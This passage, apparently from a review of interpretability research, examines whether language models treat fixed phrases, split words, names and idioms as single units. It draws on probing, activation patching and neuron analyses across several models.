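The effects are real, but even the largest one leaves "up" clearly visible. A logit z corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For OLMo-3 7B, the fitted model gives these values:

| Phrase | Logit | Probability of "up" |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.25 | 99.97% |
| One standard deviation more predictable | 5.53 | 99.6% |
| Two standard deviations more predictable | 2.81 | 94% |
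| Two more predictable and two more frequent | 0.77 | 68% |

When predictability is one standard deviation higher, the logit is still about 5.5, so the classifier would be wrong about one such vector in 250 if its probabilities were accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the strictest reading of "atomic", in which the parts can no longer be recovered once the whole has formed. The classifier becomes unsure only at the extremes, and the values there assume that the trend is linear.

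The result for "up" may be compatible with token erasure, in which the last token of a name quickly becomes unreadable from its own vector. The probes of Feucht and colleagues had to pick one token out of 32,000 or more, while the classifier for "up" only had to separate one word from everything else, and it had 1,000 examples of that word. A trace too weak for the probes to identify may still be enough for such a classifier. Someone could test this by training a classifier for "States" alone and applying it at the end of "United States".

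Many of the phrases in the experiment are also hard to predict. For OLMo-3 7B, the median log-odds is −5.38, so in half of the phrases "up" follows the verb less than 0.5% of the time. The most predictable phrase has log-odds of 2.74, or 94%. Judging by this range, one standard deviation is roughly 2 units of log-odds. An increase of that size would raise the chance of "up" from 0.5% to about 3%.

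Most of the test phrases therefore resemble "a new" more than "United States". The study shows that a model's vector for "up" changes as the word goes from very unlikely to somewhat less unlikely. Phrases whose ending is nearly certain are too few to affect the average trend much, and they could behave differently. A plot of only the phrases in which "up" has a probability above one half would be more relevant to fixed phrases.

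More fundamentally, the classifier only measures what information the vector loses. If "up" is harder to recognise in "pick up", the vector might now represent a meaning of the phrase, such as lifting something or learning a language. It might instead contain more information about the verb, the sentence or the next word, and not represent the phrase at all. The experiment didn't test whether the vector contains information about the phrase that the separate words don't supply.

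### "Up" after a verb may be a different kind of word

The classifier learned from prepositions, as in "the road up the hill". In "she picked up the book", "up" is a particle. It belongs to the verb, which is why it can also come after the object, as in "she picked the book up". Particles and prepositions differ in grammar and often in meaning, so a model would probably represent them differently whether or not it stores any phrases.

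Houghton and colleagues reply that this would lower the logit for all phrases with a verb, whereas they found a gradual decline. But a mixture of particles and prepositions could also produce a gradual decline. With 4,081 entries, the test set probably includes more than true phrasal verbs, even allowing for different forms of each verb. It may include combinations such as "walked up", where "up" can be an ordinary preposition ("walked up the hill"). If particles are more common in frequent and predictable phrases, the average logit would fall steadily with both frequency and predictability, even if the model distinguished only two kinds of "up".

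They designed their second experiment to address such objections. They added 1,000 different words containing the letters "up", such as "cup" and "puppy", to the classifier's positive examples, so it had to recognise "up" regardless of meaning. If the first result came only from the preposition's meaning, that result should disappear.

| Model | Effect of frequency | Effect of predictability |
|---|---|---|
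| OLMo-3 7B | −0.84 | −2.00 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.84 | +0.14 |
| 350 million | −0.71 | −0.87 |
| 125 million | −0.76 | −0.09 (interval includes zero) |

The frequency effect passed this test in all four models. The predictability effect remained strong in OLMo-3 7B but was inconsistent in the three small models. One had a clear negative effect, one had no clear effect, and the largest had a small positive effect, meaning that "up" was slightly easier to recognise in more predictable phrases. These three models were trained on the same text and differ mainly in size, so it's hard to see why predictability would make one store phrases and another do the reverse.

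The broader classifier doesn't rule out the grammatical explanation either. Half of its positive examples are prepositions and none are particles, so it could still treat a particle as unusual. A better control would be to train the classifier on particles from rare phrasal verbs, then test whether it treats "up" differently in frequent and predictable ones. The statistical analysis could instead include the grammatical role of "up" in each sentence.

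Using the final layer is also a problem because vectors there mostly serve to predict the next token. "End up" is often followed by "in" or "with", while a preposition is usually followed by a noun phrase. If predictable phrases have more distinctive continuations, their final-layer vectors would differ from the preposition's for that reason alone. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of predictability begins in the early layers, so this can't be the whole explanation, but it could account for part of the final-layer value.

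### The same experiment with speech

Houghton and colleagues also tested Whisper-small, a speech-to-text model with an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the words. They used 1,460 phrases from recorded speech and included the duration of each spoken "up" in the analysis, since speakers tend to shorten it in familiar phrases.

In the decoder, predictability lowered the logit by 0.70 and frequency lowered it by 0.18. In the encoder, the effects were −0.07 and +0.06, and both intervals include zero. With a classifier also trained on words containing the sound of "up", predictability had a negative effect in both the encoder and the decoder. When the analysis included both predictors, frequency had a positive effect in the encoder and no clear effect in the decoder.

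The speech results from Whisper support the finding that predictability changes the vector for a written token, but they are weak evidence that the same thing happens with sound. During the experiment, the decoder received the correct written transcript, so at the position of "up" it had the same kind of input as a text model. The encoder, which is the part that resembles a listener, showed no clear effect in the main experiment.

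### Separating the parts from the combination

Houghton and colleagues argue that a model that builds phrases from their parts should represent "up" the same way in every context. But attention changes a transformer's vector at "up" after any verb, even one that never came before "up" in its training data, so no transformer meets this standard. A useful test has to measure whether the change is more than the words' separate contributions can explain.

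A second study from the same group measures this directly, though for single words and not for phrases. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, look at words that can belong to two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They average a model's vectors for each word in each class and split every average into four parts:

M(word, class) = μ + α(word) + β(class) + γ(word, class)

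Here μ is the overall average, α is what a word contributes in both classes, β is what a class contributes to all words, and γ is the interaction, the remainder specific to one combination, such as "walk" as a verb.

As a small example, suppose that the vectors consist of a single number:

| | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| walk | 0 | 1 |
| run | 1 | 3 |

The overall average is 1.25. "Run" averages 2, so it contributes 0.75, and the verb column also averages 2, so being a verb contributes another 0.75. Adding both contributions to the overall average gives a predicted value of 2.75 for "run" as a verb. The actual value is 3, so the interaction is 0.25.

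With real vectors, γ would also include random differences between sentences. The researchers therefore split the sentences into two halves, calculate γ in each half and count only what the halves have in common. This procedure detected an interaction in about 5% of simulated cases that had none, which is the expected false-positive rate.

They applied it to six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, three from the Pythia family and three trained on the small, human-scale corpus. For nouns and verbs, the interaction made up 10% to 24% of the structure in the final layer, and the words' own contributions made up most of the rest. For subjects and objects, it made up 5% to 9%. The interaction was almost absent from the stored token vectors and grew in later layers. It also carried usable information. After the researchers removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general,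 a probe on the largest Pythia model could still tell a word's noun and verb uses apart with 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Combinations that nobody put in the data

On its own, this looks like good evidence that models store specific combinations. But the researchers also trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled every regularity. Each language had 60 words and four classes, and the probability of the next token depended on separate contributions from the word, the class, their combination and the context. In some languages they set the combination's contribution to zero, so knowing the combination added nothing to knowing the word and the class separately.

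Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, formed an interaction anyway. The researchers detected one in 45% of these runs, nine times the expected false-alarm rate. Purely linear networks can't form one, because they only add up separate contributions.

The table for "walk" and "run" shows how it happens. Its numbers come from one ReLU unit, which adds two inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero. One input is 0 for "walk" and 2 for "run", and the other is −1 for a noun and +1 for a verb. The sums are −1 for "walk" as a noun, 1 for "walk" as a verb, 1 for "run" as a noun and 3 for "run" as a verb. The unit changes only the first, from −1 to 0. This creates an interaction in all four cells, including "run" as a verb, whose sum did not change. The unit applies the same rule to every pair and stores nothing about any combination.

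An interaction therefore shows that a model does more than add the words' vectors, but not that it stores the combination, because a general nonlinear rule for combining words will also produce vectors that differ from a sum. If "atomic" refers to how the phrase is represented, such a rule counts against the phrase being atomic, since it derives the phrase's representation from its words.

The interactions in the artificial languages were small, with a median of 0.6% of the structure in the widest networks. Those in the language models were at least seven times as large. Nonlinearity may still be responsible for much of them, because a transformer has many nonlinear layers where the small networks had one, and the effect may accumulate. Real language also contains true interactions, since "walk" and "run" differ in how their meanings change between noun and verb. To separate these causes,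 researchers would need to train a transformer on an artificial language without interactions and measure any interactions that appear.

The same reasoning applies to the result for "up". When a model reads "pick", its vector at that position encodes "up" as a likely next token. If an attention layer copies some of that vector to the next position, then the more strongly the verb predicted "up", the more the vector there will differ from that of the preposition "up". A single mechanism that works for all verbs could therefore make this difference grow with predictability, even if the model stores no entry for "pick up".

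Researchers could apply the decomposition to phrases by using verbs such as "pick", "give" and "turn" as one set of parts and "up", "out" and "off" as the other. If the interaction were larger for "give up" than for an equally frequent but less predictable pair, that would be a first sign that the model treats "give up" specially. To show that the model stores the phrase's representation, researchers would also have to show that a rule fitted to other pairs fails to reproduce it, and that the model uses the part the rule fails to capture.

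## How early layers join tokens into one representation

A probe shows what information a vector holds, but not which layers put it there or whether the model uses it. Experiments on detokenization, the joining of a split word's pieces, address both questions. Attention in the early layers copies information from a word's earlier pieces to its last one, and MLP layers turn the result into a vector close to the one for the whole word. There is much less evidence about phrases made of complete words.

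### Neurons that respond to compound words

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, trace the term "detokenization" to 2022, when researchers found neurons that respond to "Libertarian", a word their tokenizer had split in two. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, then searched seven Pythia models for neurons that respond to compounds. They chose 21 compounds, including "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something different together than apart. A neuron for "social security" had to activate at "security" after "social", but not in "national security" or "social media". Many neurons passed this kind of test almost perfectly.

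On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in Pythia-70M activates for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". A single neuron like this can't identify a compound, but several together can if each responds to a different mix of other phrases. The responses below are invented.

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
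| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| prime factors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hot dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| real estate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three neurons from one layer, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Different phrases can share neurons with little confusion because only one pair of tokens can end at any given position, so a layer can recognise many more phrases than it has neurons.

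These neurons activate at the last word of the compound, so they are evidence about whether early layers join its tokens into one representation. They suggest that early layers recognise "social security" without any part dedicated to it. But Gurnee and colleagues chose these compounds for their unusual meanings, so the result is weak evidence about phrases such as "based on".

### Attention to matching tokens

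Before an MLP layer can recognise "social security", attention has to bring information about "social" to the position of "security". Kamoda and colleagues studied this step in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, by examining the weights of its first attention layer without running the model on any text. They split each attention score into six terms. The term that compares the current token i with an earlier token j is, apart from a scaling factor,

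eᵢ W eⱼᵀ

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the two tokens' stored vectors and W is a matrix that each head learns. A high value means that token i tends to attend to token j wherever the two appear. Other terms depend on position and favour nearby tokens.

When the current token is "iens", head 7 scores "sap" and "Al" highest among 50,257 tokens. These complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top five include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The head therefore links the words of a name just as it links the pieces of a word. Kamoda and colleagues also measured how well each head's scores pick out frequent bigrams, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Head 7 averaged 0.88, the highest of the 12 heads.

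*Localising recognition*, a forum post, reports that the same head attends almost entirely to the previous word in "Social Security", "hot dog" and "real estate", but spreads its attention over about five tokens in made-up pairs such as "Hot cat". A first-layer neuron that receives the head's signal activates for the familiar pairs but not for the made-up ones.

The test used only five pairs of each kind, so the post checks the finding by using the head's and neuron's weights to list other pairs the model should recognise. The list includes "stock market", "United Airlines" and "Mexico City", but also "electrical flowers", "Heavy Dad" and "Pope Anna". One would expect such mistakes from a matrix that has to match thousands of words with each other in compressed form, but not from a stored list of phrases.

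### Reading a whole word from its last piece

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) asked whether the vector at a word's last token represents the whole word. They first tested whether Llama-2-7b distinguishes words from nonwords, which they made by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 words of two to four tokens while keeping typical endings such as "ing" in place. A simple classifier applied to the vector at the last token was close to chance in the first layers but reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. At the second-to-last token it reached only 61%, so the difference between words and nonwords depends mainly on the word being complete.

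Next, the researchers split words that are normally single tokens, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the vector at the last piece with the stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the original word was the closest match more than 80% of the time. When they introduced a typo instead, the model still matched about 40% of the words to the correct spelling.

Words that are normally split into several tokens have no stored vector to compare with. For these, the researchers gave the model a prompt to repeat a word and inserted the vector from the word's last token. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the whole word in 64% of cases. For 23% of the words, it never succeeded with a vector from any layer.

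A model could repeat a word using a vector that stores its pieces separately and in order, so repetition is limited evidence of a whole-word representation. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar task, regenerating a name from a vector. This worked up to 64% of the time with vectors from the last token, compared with 51% with the average of the tokens' stored vectors. The last token's vector therefore holds more than a mixture of the pieces, although the extra information could be partly about their order.

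The results for split words and typing errors are harder to explain this way, because the vector resembles that of the correct single token. Kaplan and colleagues also found signs that MLP layers produce this resemblance. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then removed the MLP outputs at "ing" that pointed to "eating". The share of words they could identify fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect.

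That test is slightly circular, since removing vectors that point to a word will make the result look less like that word. Testing the model's behaviour avoids this problem. When country names were split in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. Removing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, and removing the outputs that pointed to the country lowered it to 41%.

### Turning "error" into "poor"

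In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) measured how attention and MLP layers each contribute to joining tokens. They took 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama-2-7b and ran each through the model both whole and split in two. They then compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the whole word at layer 30 of 32. They call the cosine similarity of these two vectors "canonicity", which equals 1 if the vectors point in the same direction.

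Canonicity predicts whether the model continues a split word as it would the whole word. The most likely next token was the same as for the whole word in 78% of the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% of the lowest fifth. For example, when "advanced" is split as "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts sensible continuations such as "technology", but when it is split as "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

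The main experiment uses activation patching, which means copying an internal vector from one run of a model into another to see what changes. The researchers paired a successful split with a failed one that shares a token. For example, "po" + "or" has a canonicity of 0.91, while "err" + "or" has a canonicity of only 0.48. The patch works as follows:

1. Run the model on "po" + "or" and record the output of the Layer 1 attention at "or". Busigin and Pinter count layers from 0, so Layer 1 is the model's second layer.
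2. Run the model on "err" + "or". At "or", replace the output of the Layer 1 attention with the recorded one. Everything else stays the same, and the earlier token is still "err".
3. Let the remaining layers process the altered vector as usual.
4. At layer 30, compare the vector at "or" with the vector for the whole word "poor".

After the patch, the vector resembles "poor" more than "error". Across 6,409 pairs that share their second token, the average similarity to the successful word rose from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful splits reached 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap between 0.44 and 0.91. Patching any other single component closed less of it. The model's top next token also matched that of the successful word in 28% of cases, up from 3.5%. A patch from an unrelated word raised this to only 3.9%.

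The other half of the experiment uses pairs that share their first token, such as "folder" and "food", both split after "fo". Layer 1 attention brings in nearly the same information in both cases, and patching it closes only 1% of the gap. Patching the output of the Layer 1 MLP closes 53% of it. Attention therefore carries information about the earlier token, and the MLP combines it with the token at the current position.

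Three heads account for most of the effect of attention, but the vectors they write point only slightly towards the stored vector for the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05. Longer words take more layers to join. Patching the whole vector at the last piece closes 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. In longer words, the middle pieces help pass information from the first piece to the last.

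### Twelve models and three ways of encoding position

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all 12 models they tested, which came from eight families. The number of layers involved varies with positional encoding, the method a model uses to represent word order. Rotary encoding makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, and ALiBi lowers attention scores as that distance grows. Learned absolute encoding gives each position in the text its own vector. For the table, the researchers patched the whole vector at the last piece and recorded how much of the gap this closed.

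| Positional encoding | Models | Gap closed at Layer 1 | Layer where 80% is closed, 2 pieces | Same, 4 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 52–83% | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 51% | 5 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 2–26% | 5–10 | 11–17 |

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative distance can attend one token back, while a model with absolute positions first has to compute which token came before. They haven't tested this explanation, and the models differ in other ways, but one comparison supports it. GPT-J and GPT-Neo were trained on the same text collection with the same tokenizer. GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reaches 80% at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reaches it at layer 5. GPT-J is also more than four times as large, so position encoding may not be the only cause of the gap.

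The three Pythia models in the study differ in depth, but all reach 80% at layer 3 for words split into two pieces. The smallest of them has 410 million parameters. If Pythia-14M needs the same number of layers, joining two pieces takes four of its six layers (0 through 3).

### Why the "the cat" control doesn't settle the question for phrases

Attention also copies information between neighbouring tokens in ordinary text, so the effect of the Layer 1 patch might be unrelated to building words. To check this, Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to 1,000 ordinary two-word sequences, paired by their second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". No single token stands for "the cat", so they measured how close the patched run's vector at layer 30 came to the other run's. They also recalculated the result for split words with this measure.

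The patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but only 6.2% for ordinary pairs of words. The early layers of Llama-2-7b therefore join pieces of a word much more strongly than two arbitrary words. If the model treated every pair of adjacent tokens as a unit, the two figures should have been similar.

Fixed phrases fall between these cases. Each word in "United States" has its own stored vector and meaning, as in "the cat". But the two words alone don't reveal which country the phrase names, just as "po" and "or" don't reveal what "poor" means. The meaning of "based on" follows more from its words, as with "the cat", although its second word is much more predictable. The control doesn't measure such phrases separately, so it can't show whether their figure would be near 6%, near 51% or in between.

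The size of the contrast may also depend partly on how the researchers selected the pairs. Every pair of split words combines a successful split with a failed one. In the failed run, the model hasn't formed a clear representation of "error", so a signal from "poor" may take effect easily. The model doesn't fail in this way on "a cat", so a patch from one successful split into another would be a fairer comparison with "the cat".

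The same method could test phrases directly. An experimenter could patch from "hot dog" into "wet dog", from "based on" into "sitting on" and from "a new" into "the new". If only "hot dog" behaved like a split word, the effect would depend on the phrase's unusual meaning. If "based on" did too, frequency or predictability could be enough to produce the effect.

### Patching "hot dog" and names

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) describes a similar experiment on one phrase. It uses Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, which continues a sentence about a hot dog with "too spicy for the child". The experiment replaces the vector at one position with the corresponding vector from a sentence about a cold dog. The continuations depend on both the position and the layer:

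| Vector replaced | At layer 2 | At layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | "panting heavily" | "too spicy" |
| was | "the hamburger" | "shivering in the cold" |

In the early layers, the model relies on the vector at "dog" to distinguish the food from an animal. In later layers it relies on the vector at "was", because attention has copied the information forward. Replacing the vector at "hot" never removes the food meaning, even though later tokens could still attend to that vector. In this sentence, the model uses the vector at the phrase's last word to represent the whole phrase.

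That still doesn't show that the vector represents the phrase as a whole at layer 2. By then the vector contains information about "hot", so replacing it with one that contains information about "cold" would change the continuation even if the model kept "hot" and "dog" separate. An ordinary phrase such as "wet dog" would probably show the same pattern. The output of the layer 4 MLP at "dog" is better evidence for a combined meaning, because it is the first to favour "fried", a word that neither "hot" nor "dog" strongly suggests by itself.

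Names show a similar concentration at the last token. *What's in a Name?* (2026) patched drug names that the tokenizer splits. In the medical model Meditron3, the effect peaked at layer 4 for the last piece of the name. It was twice as large as at the second-to-last piece and 50 times as large as at the first. However, the paper attributes the models' answers to a shortcut based on affixes, so the models may recognise a typical ending without identifying the drug.

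In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that identify well-known people, places and other entities. For each of 200 names, they picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the name's last token across different prompts. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5. Reversing the output of Barack Obama's neuron cut the model's recall of facts about him to 12% of its normal level and left its recall for Donald Trump almost unchanged. The researchers found a specific effect of this kind for 131 of the 200 names.

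They also tested whether activating one neuron is enough to stand in for a name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at that position to the average for all names, and activated the neuron for the missing name. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions in 63% of cases, compared with 2% when they activated another name's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each name, which may have inflated the result. The effects in the other six models were weaker or less consistent.

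These neurons look like good candidates for atomic units, but the full list of names shows that some are less specific. "Helen of Troy" has the same neuron as "Troy", "Empire of Japan" the same as "Japan", and "Atlético de Madrid" the same as "Madrid". These neurons probably respond to the last word rather than the complete name. However, "New Mexico" has a different neuron from "Mexico", so the first word can matter. Many of the other names, such as "Paris", may be single tokens that need no joining.

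### Retrieval or continuous composition

In Kaplan and colleagues' account of detokenization, attention first gathers a word's pieces, and the MLP layers then retrieve the word from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter reject the idea that the MLP retrieves discrete entries, as a model would from an explicit table like the one the Engram architecture adds. They base this on an experiment in which they multiplied the output of the Layer 1 MLP at the last piece by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, then declined, with no threshold at which the word suddenly appeared.

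A smooth curve doesn't rule out retrieval, because the scaling takes place after the MLP has calculated its output. Suppose that the MLP is a strict dictionary that returns the vector (0, 1) for a recognised word and nothing otherwise. The stream already contains (1, 0), and the whole word is (1, 1). Multiplying the dictionary's output by α gives (1, α), whose cosine similarity to the whole word is

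(1 + α) ÷ √(2 × (1 + α²))

| α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to whole word | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

This curve also rises smoothly to a peak at α = 1 and then falls, although the lookup is all or nothing. The experiment is better evidence that later layers respond gradually to the MLP's output. To test the lookup, researchers would have to vary the MLP's input, for example by changing the attention signal from "err" to "po" in small steps and checking whether its output jumps.

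The two accounts are also more similar than the word "retrieval" suggests. Kaplan and colleagues call the lexicon "soft" and say it combines several vectors and can supply the same word in more than one layer. This fits the finding that canonicity is still 0.78 without the Layer 1 MLP, which means other layers must also contribute.

A model can process tokens smoothly and still store information about particular combinations. No general rule for combining tokens could derive the meaning of "poor" from "po" and "or", so the model's parameters must contain information specific to that pair. It is still unclear whether this information forms a separate entry or is spread across many neurons and layers.

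In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how early layers join the tokens of names made of complete words, by examining how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. According to the second post in the series, the first two layers mainly combine the parts of the name at its last token. For two-token names, the researchers could replace these layers with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The next five MLP layers then produced a vector from which a linear probe could read the sport with 86% accuracy.

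Adding the vectors for a first name and a surname isn't enough to identify a person. The vectors for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" add up to the same total as those for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". A linear readout that responds to both real basketball players must therefore also respond to at least one of the invented names. The MLP layers have to respond to the combination of names, not just to each name separately.

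Several tests in the next post from Google DeepMind contradict the simplest solution, in which neurons each detect certain names and supply all the facts about them at once. The researchers identified nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, then switched off neurons one at a time. Different facts depended on mostly different neurons. Blocking the connections between the five MLP layers also damaged recall, so the layers work in sequence.

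The researchers found partial support for a different process, in which earlier layers make names that share a word less alike and later layers attach the facts. The MLP layers mostly scored 60% to 70% on a scale where 0% means a layer's output is a plain sum of contributions from the two names and 100% means no trace of the sum remains. These layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, so they don't apply one fixed rule to every combination.

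Pythia-2.8B therefore stores information about particular pairs of words, spread across more than one place. A model also needs to store something about "United States" to connect the phrase with Washington or the dollar. This argument doesn't apply to "based on", because there are no comparable facts about that phrase.

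## Idioms: fixed phrases whose meaning differs from their words

Storing information about whole phrases can help a model process idioms as well as names. The usual meanings of "kick" and "bucket" don't suggest dying, so a model that interprets "kick the bucket" correctly must have learned a meaning for the combination. Some idioms, such as "crying over spilt milk", also have very predictable endings, which makes them relevant to how models predict phrases as well as how they represent them. Many idioms can also be meant literally, so researchers can test whether a model loses the literal reading once it recognises the idiom.

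### Recalling the last word

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, used idioms to study how models recall memorised text. They argued that a correct ending shows recall if the last word is the only correct continuation in any normal context and no smaller part of the phrase is enough to suggest it. "Crying over spilt" could sensibly end in "wine" or "juice", so a model that answers "milk" has probably memorised the phrase. "It's raining cats and" fails the second condition because "cats" alone suggests "dogs".

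They collected English idioms from four sources and removed more than half of them with three filters:

- Idioms of fewer than four words, because a beginning such as "break a" has many possible endings.
- Idioms whose last word at least three of four language models could predict from a fragment of the beginning, such as "go back to the drawing board".
- Idioms whose last word closely resembles an earlier word in meaning, such as "boys will be boys".

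This left 814 idioms. An idiom counts as memorised if the model's top prediction is the correct last word. GPT-2 medium had memorised 45% of them and GPT-2 large 48%. Two versions of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, had memorised 28% and 37%.

Haviv and colleagues tracked how the prediction forms by applying each model's output table to the vector in every layer to get provisional probabilities for the next token. For memorised idioms, the correct word rises through the ranking before its probability increases much. In GPT-2 large, it starts at a rank of about 3,000 on average and approaches the top by layer 20 of 36, while its probability is still below 0.1. The later layers then raise the probability above 0.6. For Wikipedia text and idioms the models hadn't memorised, the top prediction ends with a probability of about 0.2, and the two stages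 are less distinct. Idioms vary a lot around these averages, though. More than half of GPT-2 medium's memorised idioms belong to a group whose last word starts much closer to the top.

The researchers also disabled most of the MLP neurons in up to three neighbouring layers of GPT-2 medium and tested 100 memorised idioms. Disabling them in the first layer changed every prediction. The effect shrank quickly over the first ten layers, and with neurons disabled in the upper layers, the model usually still predicted the right word but with lower probability. This supports the view that early layers select the word. But the first MLP layer also does much of the processing of ordinary word pairs, so disabling its neurons would probably change many predictions unrelated to idioms.

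The two stages may be typical of confident predictions in general. In GPT-2 medium, the final probability alone separated memorised from non-memorised idioms with 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier that used the probabilities from all layers. The two stages also appeared in 786 factual statements that the model completed correctly. A fairer comparison would use literal phrases with equally predictable endings, such as "the president of the United States".

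These results concern only prediction. A model can supply "milk" after "spilt" without knowing that the phrase is about pointless regret. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) tested both recall and understanding, and found that models understood idioms they had memorised notably better than idioms they hadn't. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and in Chinese some models also did well on idioms they hadn't memorised. Recall and understanding are therefore related, but a model can recall an idiom without understanding it, or understand one it hasn't memorised.

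### "Kicked the bucket", layer by layer

Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, studied how the figurative meaning forms at an idiom's last word in Gemma 2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The study compared three kinds of sentence: one with the idiom ("He kicked the bucket"), one that states its meaning ("He died"), and altered versions that keep the literal sense but are not idioms ("He punched the bucket"). If the model encodes the figurative meaning, the vector at the idiom's last word should be closer to the vector for "died" than the vectors from the altered versions are. For "That was a piece of cake", the cosine similarity to "That was easy" reached about 0.6 by layer 4, while the altered versions stayed below about 0.45.

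Gomes then replaced the signals between components, one connection at a time, with signals from an altered sentence, and kept each replacement that hardly changed the similarity. The connections whose original signals had to be restored form the idiom's circuit. Gomes did this for eight idioms and examined only connections between different tokens.

For "He kicked the bucket", the process runs as follows, with layers and heads numbered from 0:

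1. While the model reads "kicked" and "the", the method detects no attention between tokens that matters for the idiom. All the important heads act at "bucket".
2. In layers 0 and 1, several heads bring information from the earlier words to "bucket". The most important is head 5 in layer 1. Replacing its signals lowers the similarity to "He died" by 0.14.
3. In layer 2, head 0 attends strongly to "kicked". Replacing its signals costs 0.20, the largest effect for this idiom. What the head looks for also depends on "the", because changing this word to "a" alters the head's behaviour.
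4. In layers 3 and 4, the vector at "bucket" moves towards "died". This must happen mainly through processing at that one position, which Gomes didn't trace. After layer 4, the idiom gains no further advantage over the altered versions.

The sequence resembles how models detokenize split words. It also suggests that the model computes the figurative meaning only once it has processed the last word. However, the method only covers signals that affect the meaning at "bucket", so it could miss components that help predict "bucket".

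Head 0 in layer 2 matters for six of the eight idioms. Gomes calls it and a few others "Idiom Heads", but head 0 doesn't respond to a general sign that a phrase is an idiom. The scores below show how strongly the head matches each noun with each verb.

| | kicked | hit | missed | faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bucket | 72 | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| sack | 14 | 81 | 25 | 44 |
| boat | 18 | 6 | 70 | 8 |
| music | 8 | 40 | 0 | 81 |

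Each noun matches the verb from its own idiom best, so the same head handles several idioms but must hold information about each pair of words. The head isn't always sensitive to exact wording. "Buckets" and "pail" match "kicked" almost as well as "bucket" does, with an average score of 66, but "songs" and "musical" score −3 with "faced".

These scores are similar to those of the GPT-2 head that links "Jackson" with "Michael". Gomes did not test ordinary fixed phrases, so the "Idiom Heads" may match familiar combinations of any kind. If head 0 in layer 2 mattered just as much for "based on", calling it an "Idiom Head" would be misleading.

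### Two readings at once

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to an idiom's literal reading. It mainly studies Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about 1 billion parameters, using 245 idioms whose literal meaning people had rated as plausible. Each idiom appears in an unfinished, ambiguous sentence such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The next word might be "old" or "sick" if the man dies, or "angry" if he kicks a container.

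For each idiom, the researchers listed 20 figurative and 20 literal continuations. They chose the words by comparing a larger model's predictions after "He would die because he was so" and "He would kick the container because he was so". The figurative score F is the total probability that Llama-3.2-1B assigns to the figurative list, and the literal score L is the total for the literal list.

They then replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idiom sentences. Replacing the attention output in layer 1 lowered F by 0.30 and raised L by 0.16. Replacing the output of early MLP layers had a similar effect, while replacements after layer 4 had almost none. The same intervention in layer 1 affected the paraphrases much less, so the damage isn't just a general failure to understand the sentence. But a paraphrase such as "kick the container"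 isn't a familiar phrase, so this control can't show whether the early layers treat idioms differently from other fixed phrases.

The researchers then copied the outputs of early MLP layers and 20 selected heads from the idiom sentence into the sentence about kicking a container. F rose by 0.17 on average and L fell by 0.29, while copying from random components changed almost nothing. This suggests that the selected components carry the figurative meaning, but the evidence is not conclusive because the first MLP layer's output at "bucket" also identifies the word itself. Copying that output may partly have turned "container" back into "bucket" and let later layers interpret the idiom as usual.

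The random control doesn't rule this out, because 16 of the 20 random heads that Oh and colleagues list are in layer 4 or later, where changes at the idiom's tokens have little effect anyway. Results also varied widely between idioms, with standard deviations of 0.49 for F and 0.58 for L.

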